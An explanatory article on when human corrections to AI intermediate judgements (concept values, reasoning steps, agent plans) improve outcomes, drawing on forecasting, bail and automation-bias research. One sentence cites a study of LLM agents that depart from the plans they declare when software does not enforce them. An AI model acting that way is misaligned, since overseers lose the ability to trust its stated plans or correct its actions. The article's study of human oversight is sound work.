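# When human corrections to a model's intermediate judgements help and when they mislead

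## What it means to correct a model's intermediate judgement

Some AI systems make readable intermediate judgements and let a person change them before the answer is final. For instance, a program that identifies birds from photographs may first check for a handful of features and then infer the species from those it finds. Given a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, it misses the dark streaks on the breast and outputs "Le Conte's sparrow". A birdwatcher notices the streaks and clicks a box labelled "striped chest", and the output changes to "Savannah sparrow". In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) introduce programs of this kind with the example of a missed striped chest. They also built one that tells these two sparrows apart.

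An *intermediate judgement* is a conclusion that a model reaches on the way to its final output and that a person can read and change. A person makes a *correction* (called an "intervention" in the technical literature) when they replace such a judgement with another value, even if the new value is wrong. For example, switching on "striped chest" for a bird with a plain chest counts as a correction.

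*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue et al., 2026) describes an example from breast ultrasound. A radiologist may find that a model has misjudged the margin or orientation of a lesion, and correct that description before reading the model's malignancy score. She expects the correction to improve the diagnosis, but whether it does depends on how the model uses the description, how accurately she judges these features herself, and what she does with the new score.

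### Concepts, reasoning steps and plans

The bird program is a *concept bottleneck model*. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named and studied this design, which revived an older idea from face and animal recognition. A *concept* is a feature with a human-readable name, such as "striped chest", that the model predicts before it predicts the answer. The model has two parts, a concept predictor g and an answer predictor f. The concept predictor takes the input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and produces one number per concept, ĉ = g(x). The answer predictor takes those numbers and produces the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). In the strict form of the design, f receives no other information about the photograph, hence the name "bottleneck". A correction replaces one or more of the numbers in ĉ, and f computes a new answer from the edited list.

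The sparrow program of Bogani and colleagues has six concepts, each with a value between −1 (absent) and +1 (present). The answer predictor multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. It outputs "Savannah" if the total is zero or more and "Le Conte's" if it is below zero. The weights and values below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Concept | Weight | Value from g | Contribution |
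|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Plain sides | −1 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Crested head | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| White throat | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Striped chest | +1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The total is −0.7, so the program outputs "Le Conte's". The birdwatcher's click sets "striped chest" to +1, which raises the total to +0.9 and changes the output to "Savannah". If the bird's sides are streaked, "plain sides" is still wrong, and she has made a *partial correction*, which fixes some wrong judgements but not others.

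Developers can train f on the true concept values, separately from g, or train g first and then train f on g's predictions. They can also train both together, with a setting that fixes how much concept accuracy counts relative to answer accuracy. Joint training can shift g's concept values towards whatever helps f, which can change the effect of a later correction.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, often writes out its working before it answers. This text is called its *reasoning trace*, and a step in it is also an intermediate judgement. Asked about the sparrow, such a model might write that the chest is plain, which rules out a Savannah sparrow, and the birdwatcher could rewrite that sentence. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, an interface that breaks a trace into short units and displays them as a tree. The user can add, edit or delete units, or have the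 model regenerate its reasoning, and then get a response based on the edited tree. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), the user rewrites the steps that contain errors and can add guidance for later steps, and the model then generates a new trace and answer. Ideally the model would pause at every step for confirmation, but current models do not support this natively, so designers can only imitate it by chaining separate rounds of output.

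The remaining form is a step in an agent's plan. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search or run code, and many agents list their steps before they act. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants could add, delete, split and reword steps before the agent turned each main step into an action. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) does something similar with a plan in the form of a graph, which four specialised agents then carry out. A plan step is a judgement about what to do, and its "real value" would often be less clear than that of a stripe on a bird.

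Human-factors engineers have studied the person's role in such arrangements for decades. They call it *supervisory control*, which means starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that a computer otherwise runs by itself. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea in work on remotely operated machines, and *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The term comes from the analogy with a supervisor who gives general directions to human staff and gets summaries back (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*).

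### Overrides, what-if changes and training labels

To *override* a model is to reject its value and use one's own. A person can override the final answer without touching any intermediate judgement, as when the birdwatcher ignores "Le Conte's", writes down "Savannah", and leaves the box for striped chest as it was. The simplest case of supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy is an override of this sort, in which a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. The operator can do this without access to the logic that set the doors moving, whereas a correction requires such access.

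A *what-if change* is a temporary change a person makes to see how the output responds, without claiming that the new value is true. Koh and colleagues begin by asking whether a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays would still predict a severe case if it had not detected a bone spur. On the screen, a what-if change and a correction are the same click. Bogani and colleagues told participants that they could use the boxes to explore whether the classification would change, but also asked them to adjust the boxes to match their own assessment and to give their own classification separately. The recorded clicks therefore mix exploration with corrections, so the number of "interventions" in such a study is not the number of errors participants believed they had found.

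Developers also use concept values to train a concept bottleneck model. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an input, its annotated concepts and the right answer. These labels shape g and f, which the model then applies to every later photograph. A correction changes a few concept values for one photograph and leaves g and f unchanged, so the model can miss the same streaks on the next bird.

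A correction changes the model's predicted concept and leaves the photograph and the bird as they were. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, distinguish this from editing the raw input, for example by digitally enhancing faint dots in a picture of skin until the detector picks them up. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a concept can improve a prediction even if the concept doesn't cause the outcome. If swelling accompanied arthritis without causing it, inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction, because swelling is evidence of the disease.

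### The model's output and the person's decision

Studies of correction measure two outcomes that are easily confused. One is the model's output after the correction, which f computes from the edited list. The other is the person's own final decision, which may differ from that output.

The value of a correction depends on how the model is used. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish decision support, where an expert makes the final decision with the model's help, from automation, where the model's output stands unless the model passes the case to a person. Passing a case to a person is called *deferral*, and a model can also defer a single judgement. In automation, the value of a correction is its effect on the output, while in decision support it is the effect on the expert's decision, which the output only partly shapes.

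In the sparrow example, a correction can affect the model's output and the birdwatcher's answer differently. Suppose she switches on "striped chest" and the output stays at "Le Conte's", but she looked closely at the chest while making the correction and answers "Savannah". The correction would count as having no effect in a study that scores outputs, but as a success in one that scores her answers. The reverse can happen if the output changes to "Savannah" and she stays with "Le Conte's" because the eyebrow looks yellow to her.

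Many experiments simulate corrections instead of having a person make them. Researchers replace the model's wrong concept values with the ones annotators recorded for each image, as Koh and colleagues did in the first concept bottleneck experiments. Each replacement is a *true correction*, one that sets a wrong judgement to its real value. Such an experiment can only measure the model's output, and researchers have to assume that somebody found the error and knew the right value.

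### The case for correction in five premises

Written out as an argument, the expectation that corrections improve the outcome rests on five premises:

1. The person notices the wrong judgement.
2. The replacement is more accurate than the value it replaces.
3. The model uses the judgement as its name suggests.
4. The change carries through to the output.
5. The person gives the new output the right weight.

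If the outcome of interest is the model's output, the argument needs only the first four premises. When a premise fails, a correction may still help, but not in the way the argument describes. The birdwatcher, for example, learned something just by looking.

**Noticing.** The program shows a detected feature as a blue box and an undetected one as a grey box. A birdwatcher who finds "Le Conte's sparrow" plausible may never compare the grey box for stripes with the bird's chest. Even if she doubts the label, she has to trace the fault to the stripes. Sheridan's *Automation* lists monitoring, diagnosing and intervening as separate functions of a supervisor, and a correction requires all three. This program has only six boxes, but the bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, and hardly anyone would check them all for each photograph. People also tend to follow an automated cue instead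 of checking other information (*automation bias*) and to check an automated system less than its error rate warrants (*complacency*).

**Accuracy of the replacement.** The hope is that a person can often recognise a feature more easily than the answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of a bird's wing colour, which may be easier to identify than its exact species. But if grass stems throw shadows across the chest of a Le Conte's sparrow, a birdwatcher may mistake them for streaks and replace a right value with a wrong one. The labels used to judge a correction can also be unreliable. In CUB, a collection of bird photographs used in much of this research, the concept labels describe the species rather than the individual picture. Bogani and colleagues, who avoided such pictures in their own study, point out that a bird photographed from behind can be labelled "striped breast" although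 its breast isn't visible. A person who didn't mark that concept as present would be describing the photograph correctly, but would be wrong according to the dataset.

**Use as named.** The box shows a feature only as present or absent, but f uses a graded number. If the table's values were +0.1 for "plain sides" and −0.3 for "striped chest", the same boxes would be blue but the total would be +0.2, which gives "Savannah". For this reason, Bogani and colleagues warned their participants that the same detected features could lead to different classifications. A click always enters the feature at full strength, so a birdwatcher who is only fairly sure of the streaks can't enter that uncertainty.

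Joint training can widen the gap between what a concept's name means and how the model uses the concept. The number for "striped chest" may come to carry other information that helps identify the species, such as the habitat behind the bird. This is *leakage*, meaning information in a concept's internal value beyond what its name describes. The birdwatcher means only that the chest is striped, but her click also erases any other information the number carried.

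Leakage is more likely with an *incomplete concept set*, one that does not contain everything needed to determine the answer. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) writes this as H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that knowing the true value of every concept in C still leaves some uncertainty about the answer Y. If the program also had to recognise a third sparrow that shared all six features with the Savannah, no setting of the boxes could separate the two, so the model would need other information to tell them apart.

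A correction to an intermediate judgement does not always change the model's output. In a model that adds up weighted concepts, a correction moves the total by the weight times the change in value, here 1 × 1.6. If the weight on "striped chest" were 0.05, the total would go from −0.13 to −0.05, and the label would stay at "Le Conte's". Developers who know that their concept set is incomplete may also give f extra information straight from the photograph, which may already reflect a chest without streaks and so weaken the correction's effect. If a model predicts features and species in parallel from the same image, correcting a feature has no effect on the predicted species. Edits to an agent's plan can fail in a similar way. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes agents that depart from their declared plan when the software does not enforce it, so editing such a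 plan may change the text without changing the actions.

A true correction can also make a model's final answer worse. *Intervention harm* is the rise in a model's expected error after true corrections. Verghese and colleagues define it as η(S) = R_S − R_∅, where R_S is the expected error once the concepts in the set S have their true values and R_∅ is the expected error before any correction. In the table, true corrections cannot do this to a typical bird, because each feature points to one species and each weight has the right sign. But suppose a Le Conte's sparrow has an unusually white throat. If the program misses both the white throat and the warm-coloured chest, the two errors push its answer in opposite directions and may cancel. Correcting only the throat could then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

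**Weighing the new output.** The birdwatcher has now seen the program miss streaks that were obvious to her, so she may stop trusting it even on birds where it is right. This is *under-reliance*; accepting its output where it is wrong is *over-reliance*. She needs *calibrated trust*, which is high where the program is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy she thinks a system is, which may differ from how trustworthy it actually is. The label now reads "Savannah sparrow" because of her own click, so if she takes it as a second opinion in favour of the streaks, she is counting her own judgement twice.

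## When replacing a judgement makes it more accurate

The birdwatcher clicks "striped chest" because she disagrees with the program, and the case for correction depends on her judgement being more accurate than the one it replaces. For a yes-or-no judgement, simple arithmetic shows when this is true. The chest is either striped or not, so when she and the program disagree, exactly one of them is right.

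### Who is right when they disagree

An override changes nothing on photographs where the person and the model agree. It repairs an error where only the person is right, and creates one where only the model is right. Overriding at every disagreement therefore raises accuracy only if

P(model wrong, person right) > P(model right, person wrong).

Suppose the program judges stripes correctly in 95% of clear photographs and the birdwatcher in 90%, and that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to misjudge a photograph the program gets wrong than any other. She alone is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of cases, and the program alone is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. They disagree on 14% of the photographs, and she is right in 4.5/14, or 32%, of those. If she overrides the program every time they disagree, she corrects 4.5 errors per hundred photographs and introduces 9.5.

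In poor light the program might manage only 60% and the birdwatcher 85%. Now they disagree far more often, and she is usually right.

| | Clear photographs | Dim photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| Person's accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Only the person is right | 4.5% | 34% |
| Only the model is right | 9.5% | 9% |
| They disagree | 14% | 43% |
| Person is right, given disagreement | 32% | 79% |

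Someone who overrides the model at every disagreement ends up with her own judgement on every photograph. The final accuracy is therefore hers, 90% on the clear photographs and 85% on the dim ones, even if her errors and the model's are not independent. So whether blanket overriding improves accuracy depends only on whether she is more accurate than the model on that set of cases.

People rarely override at every disagreement, though, and selective overriding can do better. Suppose one photograph in ten is dim. The program is right 91.5% of the time overall and the birdwatcher 89.5%, so overriding at every disagreement would lower accuracy by two points. If she overrides only on the dim photographs, accuracy rises to 94%, which is better than either alone.

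The reverse can also happen. If a third of the photographs were dim, she would be more accurate overall than the model, at 88% to its 83%. But if she overrode it only on the clear ones, perhaps because she felt surest there, accuracy would fall to 80%. The effect of her corrections depends on how often she is right in the disagreements she acts on, which her overall skill predicts poorly.

The birdwatcher's errors are often not independent of the program's, because a shadow that misleads the program may mislead her too. Suppose that both err on the same 4% of clear photographs. She alone is then right in 1% of cases and the program alone in 6%, so she is right in only one disagreement in seven. If they never erred together, she would be right in one in three. In general, if h is the person's accuracy, m the model's and d the rate of disagreement, the person is right in a share ½ + (h − m)/(2d)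 of disagreements. The less accurate party therefore cannot be right in most disagreements across a whole set of cases, so the birdwatcher has to find a subset where she is more accurate than the program.

Errors can also differ in cost. Take the breast ultrasound example, and suppose the program describes a lesion's margin as smooth while the radiologist thinks it irregular, which is a warning sign. Let a wrong "smooth" cost nine times as much as a wrong "irregular". Even if she is right in only 32 of 100 such disagreements, keeping the program's value costs 32 × 9 = 288 units and overriding it costs 68, so she should override. When the program's value is "irregular" and hers is "smooth", she should override only if she is right more than 90% of the time. The rule is to override when

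q > c_override / (c_override + c_keep),

where q is the probability that she is right in that kind of disagreement, c_override is the cost of overriding wrongly, and c_keep is the cost of wrongly keeping the model's value. With equal costs the threshold is one half.

### Private information

The best reason for a less accurate person to override a more accurate model is *private information*, meaning something relevant that the person knows and the model can't access. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who has just learned that the professor broke a leg should drop the prediction, even if the formula is ordinarily more accurate than she is. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can tell that one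 makes the trip unlikely.

Meehl mainly argued for formulas in his book, and later research supported him. In the 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counts 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians' informal judgement, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians. A CogSci Summaries page on a 1989 paper by Dawes and colleagues reports the same results even when judges could use any information they chose. A broken leg is an unusual case because the observer can hardly be mistaken about it and its effect is nearly certain. If the professor merely looked tired, the formula would probably still be the better guide.

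In the sparrow example, the birdwatcher has private information if she took the photograph herself and saw the bird turn to show a streaked chest. If she has only the photograph the program was given, her override can help only if she reads it better than the program does. Private information can also help with one judgement without helping much with another. Having heard the bird sing may help her name the species, but it is little help in judging whether the program has misread the bird's eyebrow.

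People do not always separate what only they know from what the model already includes. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes supply chain planners who adjusted about 5% of an AI system's demand forecasts. Only half of their changes made the forecasts more accurate. The planners tended to adjust for weather or discounts that the system had already factored in.

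Radiologists made a related mistake in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who holds private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. In this model, the benefit of the recommendation depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

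People can also waste private information by always compromising with an algorithm in the same way. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong proposed that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. They call this *naive advice weighting*.

A planner who always gives her own forecast the same weight will rely on it too much in ordinary weeks and too little when she has information the algorithm lacks. Suppose that weight is 40%, and the algorithm forecasts sales of 500 umbrellas. In an ordinary week her hunch is 450, so she enters 480 and changes a good forecast for no reason. In another week she knows of a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, and expects 800. She enters 620, which is far too low if she is right.

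Balakrishnan and colleagues ran an online experiment in which participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to deviate from the algorithm's prediction, which cut error by 34%.

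The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compare asking someone for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. They prove that the second question leads to more accurate predictions because human judgements contain random error. A complete forecast includes the person's errors about everything, including what the algorithm already handles well.

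This suggests that a program with checkboxes should show the birdwatcher the concept predictor's input. If she knows that the predictor received only a cropped picture of the head and chest, she can tell which of her observations add information it didn't have.

### What happens when planners adjust forecasts

Demand forecasting provides decades of evidence on this question. Software predicts how many units of a product will sell, a planner may change the number, and the company then decides how much to make or order. The forecast feeds into a later decision, much like a concept value, and sales later show whether the planner's number or the software's was closer.

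The best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a drug maker, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

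*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an article on the same companies, reports that adjustments outside the retailer reduced error by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that the reduction would have exceeded 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts, many of them only slightly. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that the planners made some of these small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job. Large changes take more nerve, so planners tend to make them only when they have solid information.

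In an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues split planners' forecast adjustments at the median size and checked how often those in each half moved the forecast in the right direction.

| Adjustment | Right direction, three manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
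| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

The manufacturers' small increases were barely better than a coin toss at getting the direction right. A correction also has to be the right size. Where the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, they had picked the right products, since the software's number had typically been about 10% too low, but their changes left the typical forecast about 9% too high. Where they lowered a forecast, they turned a typical excess of 14% into a shortfall of about 2%. The planners could often tell that a forecast was wrong, but when they expected good news they tended to raise it too far.

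Whether these increases helped also depends on which average is used. They cut the manufacturers' median error from 20.2% to 17.6% but raised the mean error from 29.1% to 39.6%, which suggests that they improved many forecasts modestly but made a smaller number very inaccurate.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. The label on a forecast can be one such cue. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, report that managers make larger adjustments after an "AI" forecast performs poorly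 than after a traditional forecast performs equally poorly.

A field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops gave a more favourable result, and its design is unusually close to the corrections discussed here. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared full automation with letting merchants override the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to compute stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher on average with the overrides.

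The web appendix to the experiment, by Kesavan and colleagues, gives the numerical counterpart of the disagreement condition. If the software forecasts 500 units and demand turns out to be 550, any increase of less than 100 brings the forecast closer, and a larger one overshoots by more than the original error. Across many forecasts, call the software's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The variance of the error after adjustment is

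σ²_ε + σ²_η + 2 cov(ε, η),

so adjustments reduce it only if cov(ε, η) < −½σ²_η. They have to run against the software's errors strongly enough to make up for the noise they add. A merchant with real private information can therefore still make forecasts worse. In this experiment the adjustments had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance with the error of about −2,065, well past the threshold of −1,181.

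Across the 17,476 products and 24 merchants in the appendix, the gains were very uneven. For products in a growth phase, mean squared error was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 with overrides. For established products, it was 2.26 and 2.25. The fifth of products with the highest gross margin the year before accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit, while overrides reduced profit for products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of that margin. Among established products, the merchants overrode 82% of forecasts for high-margin products and 79% for low-margin ones, so they were evidently not holding back where their changes brought no benefit.

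### Bail judges and risk scores

The forecasting studies could compare every forecast with actual sales, but in bail decisions some outcomes can't be observed. A judge sees an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, then decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime after release.

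Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem using data from a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct among those she releases, even if her predictions are poor. To separate accuracy from strictness, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her with a rule that would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. For every defendant she released whom the rule would detain, she must have detained one whom it would release, so any difference in misconduct comes from cases where she and the rule differ.

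The outcomes of detained defendants were still missing. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so defendants detained by one judge resembled others released by a more lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues used the misconduct rates across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of judges made override decisions that were no better than random ones.

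The better judges were similar to the others in experience, in how often they overrode the algorithm, and in the kinds of defendant they did it for, based on the information the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues then built another algorithm that predicted each judge's own release decisions from that shared information. The better judges made better decisions than the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that they were adding something useful from what only they could see. The weaker judges made worse decisions than their imitations, which copied their general approach but left out their case-by-case departures.

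In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but much of what the weaker judges used did not predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence for these explanations suggestive, and it is less secure than their main comparison of misconduct rates.

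The average effect of overrides in this court is therefore a poor description of any particular judge's results. A rule against overrides would have lowered misconduct overall, but it would also have prevented the improvements made by the best tenth of judges.

### Evidence from experiments on people working with AI

Bail judges and planners might be unusual, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It analyses 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Matching the better of the two is a demanding benchmark, and people with AI did usually beat people without it.

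People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

If participants had overridden the AI every time they disagreed with it, their accuracy would have been 55% in the first task and 81% in the second. In both tasks they were clearly more selective than that. With the birds, they must have been good at judging when to override the AI and when to accept its answer. With the reviews, they often accepted the AI's answer but still overrode it too many times when it was right. It seems plausible that people who are weak at a task are also weak at recognising a model's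 mistakes in it, though these averages can't establish the reason.

In a fact-checking study, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overestimated their own accuracy than because they underestimated the AI's. The best policy identified in the study left cases to the AI when it was confident and passed uncertain ones to people, which is close to deferral.

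The experiments in the meta-analysis also used systems from 2023 or earlier, and in some fields models have since become more accurate relative to people. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. If those physicians had replaced the system's diagnosis whenever they disagreed with it, accuracy would have fallen to 36%. These figures are for final diagnoses, and a physician may still judge a particular intermediate finding more accurately than the system.

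### Aims that the accuracy score omits

All of these comparisons assume that the person was trying to be accurate about what the researchers measured. People who override a judgement may have a different goal, and then a low score is weak evidence of incompetence.

At the retailer in the four-company study, for example, planners' upward adjustments doubled the average forecast error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much demand was likely. Raising a forecast from 500 to 550 for that purpose is reasonable even if sales then come to 500.

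The spare-parts experiment shows the same gap, here between forecast accuracy and profit. Kesavan and colleagues stress that better forecasts don't necessarily raise profits, because an error on a high-earning product matters more than the same error on a low-earning one.

This defence is weaker for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and then with each kind of misconduct weighted by its social cost. The results were similar each time, so the judges' poor performance does not seem to come from caring more about one kind of misconduct than another.

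Judges may still have concerns that no such measure captures. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright takes this to suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A judge may, for example, expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

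Changing an intermediate judgement for a legitimate reason can still do harm if that reason should be dealt with at another step. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer might mark a margin as irregular although she thinks it is probably smooth. The earlier calculation supported this only under the assumption that no later step accounted for the harm of a missed cancer. If the hospital already orders a biopsy at a low malignancy score for that reason, her change counts the same harm twice.

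The retailer had a version of this problem, because it called its padded numbers "forecasts" and other managers could easily mistake them for estimates of demand. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to forecast the most likely demand first, then adjust separately for the costs of having too much or too little stock.

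## Why people miss wrong judgements: automation bias and complacency

The birdwatcher can override the program only if she notices that she disagrees with it. A planner or a bail judge usually has her own view to compare with the software's output, but the birdwatcher may have no view about the bird's chest if she never looked at it. Pilots, radiologists and others who work with automated systems also miss the systems' errors, sometimes when the contrary evidence is on the same screen.

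### Omission, commission and complacency

Human-factors researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act on a problem because the automated system gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong automated cue without checking it against other information, or despite contradicting information.

If the program misses the streaks and leaves "striped chest" grey, nothing prompts the birdwatcher to check, and she makes an omission error if she moves on. If it lights up "crested head" for a smooth-headed bird and she accepts that, she makes a commission error. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because she might read a grey box either as the absence of a finding or as a finding that the chest is plain.

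Complacency means checking less than the program's error rate warrants. If the error rate warrants a look at every box and a reviewer looks at one in ten, she is complacent even on a day when the program makes no mistakes. Someone who checks as much as she should will still miss an error now and then, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise catch. Skitka's final report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

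Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and the map were always right.

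Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The middle row of this table follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
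|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about eleven correct responses to the students' total and removed about six. At those rates, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, assuming the students kept checking as little as they did.

The experiment is much better evidence that the aid itself caused the omissions than of a problem in modern cockpits. Both groups faced the same events, so general carelessness would have affected them equally. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as an alarm about modern cockpits, but the participants were students who had ten minutes of practice.

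Excessive trust in the aid does not seem to explain the errors either, since the students who used it guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can doubt a system and still rely on it to monitor for them.

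### Why people check reliable systems least

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both problems and argues that attention is central to each. Complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and her manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Checking a system that is working takes attention she could have given to something else, and after a long run of correct outputs she checks less often. Usually nothing goes wrong, and when something does she may not notice, so she has little reason to check more often again.

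A more reliable system makes this worse because each check is less likely to find anything. Suppose the sparrow program gets 2% of its boxes wrong and the birdwatcher needs three seconds to compare a box with the photograph. On average, she will find one error every fifty boxes, or every two and a half minutes. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, she will find one every 25 minutes. Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, so an error rate of 2% would mean about two wrong values per photograph, and finding them could take more than five minutes.

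People can look at the evidence and still miss a wrong judgement. Experiments on commission errors suggest three ways people end up following a wrong cue. They may not check the other information fully, they may see that it contradicts the system but discount it, or they may look straight at it without taking it in. The birdwatcher could glance at a streaked chest, with the grey box fresh in her mind, and see a plain one.

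If attention is the problem, telling people to be careful should have a limited effect. Skitka's second experiment tested this with 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could verify the aid's directives and another that they had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

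Only the teaching clearly reduced commission errors, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for students who had only been told that they could verify. The order to verify, the on-screen reminder and a second crew member had no detectable effect. None of the measures reduced omission errors. One plausible reason is that a directive gives a person something to question, but when the aid misses an event, nothing prompts her to check.

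Parasuraman and Manzey found both automation bias and complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. An ornithologist would recognise the streaks at once if she looked at the bird's chest, but her knowledge of sparrows does not ensure that she looks. Seeing the system fail changes how people use it more than seeing it work does.

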